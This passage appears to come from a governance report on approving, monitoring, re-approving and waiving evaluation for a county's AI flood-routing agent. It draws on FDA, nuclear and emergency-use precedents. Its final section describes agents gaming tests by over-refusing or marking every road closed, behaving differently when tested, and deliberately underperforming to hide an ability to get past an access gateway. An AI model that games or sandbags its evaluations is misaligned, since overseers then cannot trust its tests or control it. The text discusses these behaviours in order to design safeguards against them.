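| An agent joins or leaves the team | Lapses for the whole team | A test of the new team |
| Memory grows older than the tests covered | The agent returns to a tested copy of its memory | Tests that start from the newer memory |
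| Monitoring detects drift | The agent drops to a lower level of autonomy | A diagnosis, then a repeat of the affected tests |
| Twelve months pass | Lapses for every task | A review of logs, incidents and new test results |

Richard and colleagues take the team rule from Reid and colleagues. It applies even if the new agent has passed its own tests, because those tests don't show how the whole team will behave.

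The county can detect unannounced changes by keeping a frozen copy of the agent, with the model, settings and memory it had at approval. Each week it gives the frozen copy a sample of requests the working agent has handled, along with recordings of the data available at the time. It runs both agents several times because their answers vary even when nothing has changed. If the frozen copy warns about a weak bridge in 48 of 50 runs and the working agent in only 39, something has probably changed.

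The comparison doesn't show which version is better. The working agent may have learned that engineers repaired the bridge, so an analyst has to check the facts. The method also misses any decline that affects both versions, such as when a new road is missing from both their maps. To catch that, the county has to compare the agent's advice with what happened in real floods. A county that rents its model can't keep a frozen copy after the vendor retires the version, unless the contract guarantees access.

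Automatic monitors can watch the agent between these comparisons. Some continually update their baseline for normal behaviour from recent data, so they detect sudden changes well but miss slow decline. An agent that loses one point a month may never trigger an alarm, even after losing 12 points in a year. Richard and colleagues recommend pairing such monitors with a fixed reference.

In their view, a primary unresolved issue is how much drift should end an approval. Too strict a rule would be impractical. If the county runs one statistical check a week and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a perfectly stable agent will trigger two or three alarms a year. The staged protocol's rule that any drift ends the permission would then keep suspending a good agent. A better first response is demotion, in which the agent stops proposing routes but still finds images while the evaluator works out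 whether the change is real. Demotion is only safe if the staff can take back the work, so the county has to keep them in practice.

Repairing the cause can be harder than finding it. Suppose the agent wrongly stored that the mill bridge is open. Deleting that entry leaves one copy in last night's shift summary and another in the routing agent's memory. Richard and colleagues note that corrections are hard to spread across agents and sessions in current designs, and that damage accumulates until every copy is corrected. Returning all the agents to their tested memory is more reliable, but it erases everything useful they have learned since the test.

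### Pre-authorised changes and re-approval

If every update needed a full test, the county might stop updating its agent, including when an update fixes a fault. Medical regulation offers a way to approve some changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how makers of medical devices that use AI can submit such a plan to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The plan is optional and has three parts:

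- **A description of the modifications** lists each planned change.
- **A modification protocol** gives the methods for developing and testing each change, and the performance it must reach.
- **An impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together.

The maker can introduce a change without a new submission only if the plan lists it, the maker follows the agreed methods and the result meets the agreed criteria. If any of these conditions fails, the maker has to assess whether the change needs a new submission, and it usually does. The plan belongs to one version of the device. When a maker uses an approved device as the benchmark for a new one, the FDA requires the new device to be compared with the benchmark as it was before any changes under its plan, so a series of small declines can't lower the standard for the next device.

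For the flood agent, a plan could cover adding river gauges of a type already in use. The protocol might require 60 replays with the new gauges, ten of them with a gauge stuck at an old reading, and no increase in serious errors. This approach works badly for a new language model because the supplier can't list how the model's behaviour will differ, so the county couldn't write a protocol that targets those differences.

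US nuclear regulators judge a change to a plant by its effect instead of by a list. According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, a plant's operator may make some changes without prior approval, but needs a licence amendment first if a change would cause more than a minimal increase in, for example, the frequency of an accident that the plant's safety analysis covers. Operators must keep a written evaluation of why each change they made without approval didn't need it, and must report these changes at least every 24 months, according to the US nuclear regulator's guidance for inspectors (NRC, 2001).

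This approach covers changes that nobody foresaw, but it depends on a safety analysis good enough to predict what a change will do, and no comparable analysis exists for agents. A report every two years would be far too slow for a service that receives a new model every few months. The nuclear rule may itself change, since the NRC is overhauling its regulations under an executive order.

Aviation regulators likewise separate minor changes to a certified aircraft design from major ones, which need a fuller approval. In both industries, review mainly starts when somebody decides to make a change, but an agent can change through use. Richard and colleagues therefore point to a proposal by Sidhu and colleagues, modelled on aviation and nuclear power, in which a measured change in behaviour triggers reaccreditation. Nobody has validated the thresholds for triggering it.

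The county can combine these approaches by pre-authorising routine changes to data and tools, repeating the whole gate for a new model, and reopening the approval when the frozen copy and the working agent diverge. The evaluator should classify each change, because the supplier has an incentive to call it routine.

### Emergency waivers

Some crises will begin before an agent has passed its evaluation. A service without a waiver procedure may then use the agent informally, with no limits and no record. Emergency authorisation in medicine is the most developed precedent. The U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies* lets the health secretary allow an unapproved drug, vaccine or device after declaring that an emergency, or a serious threat of one, justifies it. The table compares the statute with an invented waiver for the county.

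| | Emergency medical authorisation | The county's waiver |
|---|---|---|
| **Who grants it** | The health secretary | The head of emergency management or one named deputy, never the supplier or the project team |
| **Evidence** | It is reasonable to believe that the product may be effective and that its benefits outweigh its risks | The agent has passed its replay tests for similar floods, and the file lists every test it has missed or failed |
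| **Alternatives** | No adequate, approved and available alternative exists | Staff can't handle the requests in time without the agent |
| **Scope** | Stated diseases, with possible limits on who may give the product | Named tasks and valleys, with no new power to act |
| **Information for users** | Known risks, the extent of what is unknown, and patients' option to refuse | A notice on every output, and the officer's right to ignore it |
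| **Duration** | Until the declaration ends or the secretary revokes the authorisation | 24 hours, with one renewal by a different official |
| **Review** | Periodic, with a written explanation of the obstacles to full approval after one year | The evaluator examines the logs within 30 days |

The statute also requires the government to publish each authorisation with its reasons, and to set conditions for reporting harmful effects where practicable. A county could publish its waivers too. An army might have to keep the details secret, but it could report the number of waivers to the legislature.

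*Assessing COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (Berman and Zettler, 2021) points out that the lower legal bar for emergency use gives the FDA flexibility but also lets in products with less robust evidence of safety and effectiveness. A waiver requires only that a product *may* work, so nobody should later treat it as proof that the product does. Similarly, one quiet night with the flood agent should not count as a pass.

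The precedent fits floods imperfectly because floods are short. Even in a military emergency, the health secretary has up to 45 days under the U.S. Code to decide whether to make the declaration, and a flood would be long over by then. The county would have to prepare most of the file in advance. Medicine does some of this too, and the FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017) includes a section on activities and submissions before any authorisation. An official at 02:10 would then only need to confirm that the flood matches the prepared case and that the staff can't cope alone.

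Consent also differs, because a patient can refuse an unapproved drug, while a villager who follows an evacuation route doesn't know that an untested agent proposed it. The officer has to protect the villager's interests, so a waiver should excuse only missing evidence and keep the human review, the limits on the agent's permissions, the logs and the means of stopping the agent.

Waivers can also become routine. The medical statute requires the one-year explanation to name specific actions that the government and the sponsor will take to overcome the obstacles to approval. Similarly, a third waiver within a year could require the county's fielding authority to fund the missing tests or withdraw the agent. There should be no waivers for decisions about nuclear weapons, because a review afterward could not undo a mistake.

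### Gamed tests and impossible thresholds

A single threshold is easy to game. If the county only limited how often an agent showed flooded roads as open, an agent could pass by marking every road as closed. It would be useless, even with no serious errors in 40 floods. The county therefore needs a second threshold, such as showing at least 90% of passable roads as open. An agent could also pass by refusing every hard question, so the gate should set a minimum share of answerable questions that it must answer.

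Suppliers can train an agent on the public archives that testers use, and a programme can nominate floods that happened on clear days. Both are harder if the evaluator chooses the test cases and keeps them secret. The supplier also should not learn exactly how much drift sets off an alarm, or it could tune the agent to stay just below that level.

The agent may behave differently in a test than in real use. The World Economic Forum asks testers to allow for deceptive behaviour, and treats deliberate underperformance in evaluations as a warning sign that calls for immediate containment and investigation. Underperformance matters most when a test is meant to show that an agent *can't* do something, such as get past the gateway that blocks its access to the warning system, because an agent that fails on purpose would appear safe. The gateway therefore has to block the agent even if it is more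 capable than it appeared in tests.

A gate can also be too strict. Showing that a catastrophic error happens less than once in 100,000 decisions would take about 300,000 independent trials without one, more than any flood archive can supply. A service that can't run that many trials can narrow the agent's role or add a barrier that makes the error harmless. If a route reaches drivers only after a crew has reported from each bridge, a wrong route causes delays instead of deaths, and a much smaller test is enough.

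Testing the current staff against the same threshold would show whether it is reasonable. If they make serious errors in 3% of floods, a rule that rejects a reviewed agent for exceeding 0.1% could block a tool that would halve those errors. Some officials may want that result because they oppose the agent for other reasons. They should say so and propose a ban, so that others can debate it.

If every agent fails, the programme will press for a lower threshold. Sometimes it will be right, because the original number was a guess. The fielding authority can change the threshold, but only in writing and for reasons that don't depend on the failed agent's score. The new threshold applies only to a new test, on floods that the agent hasn't seen.
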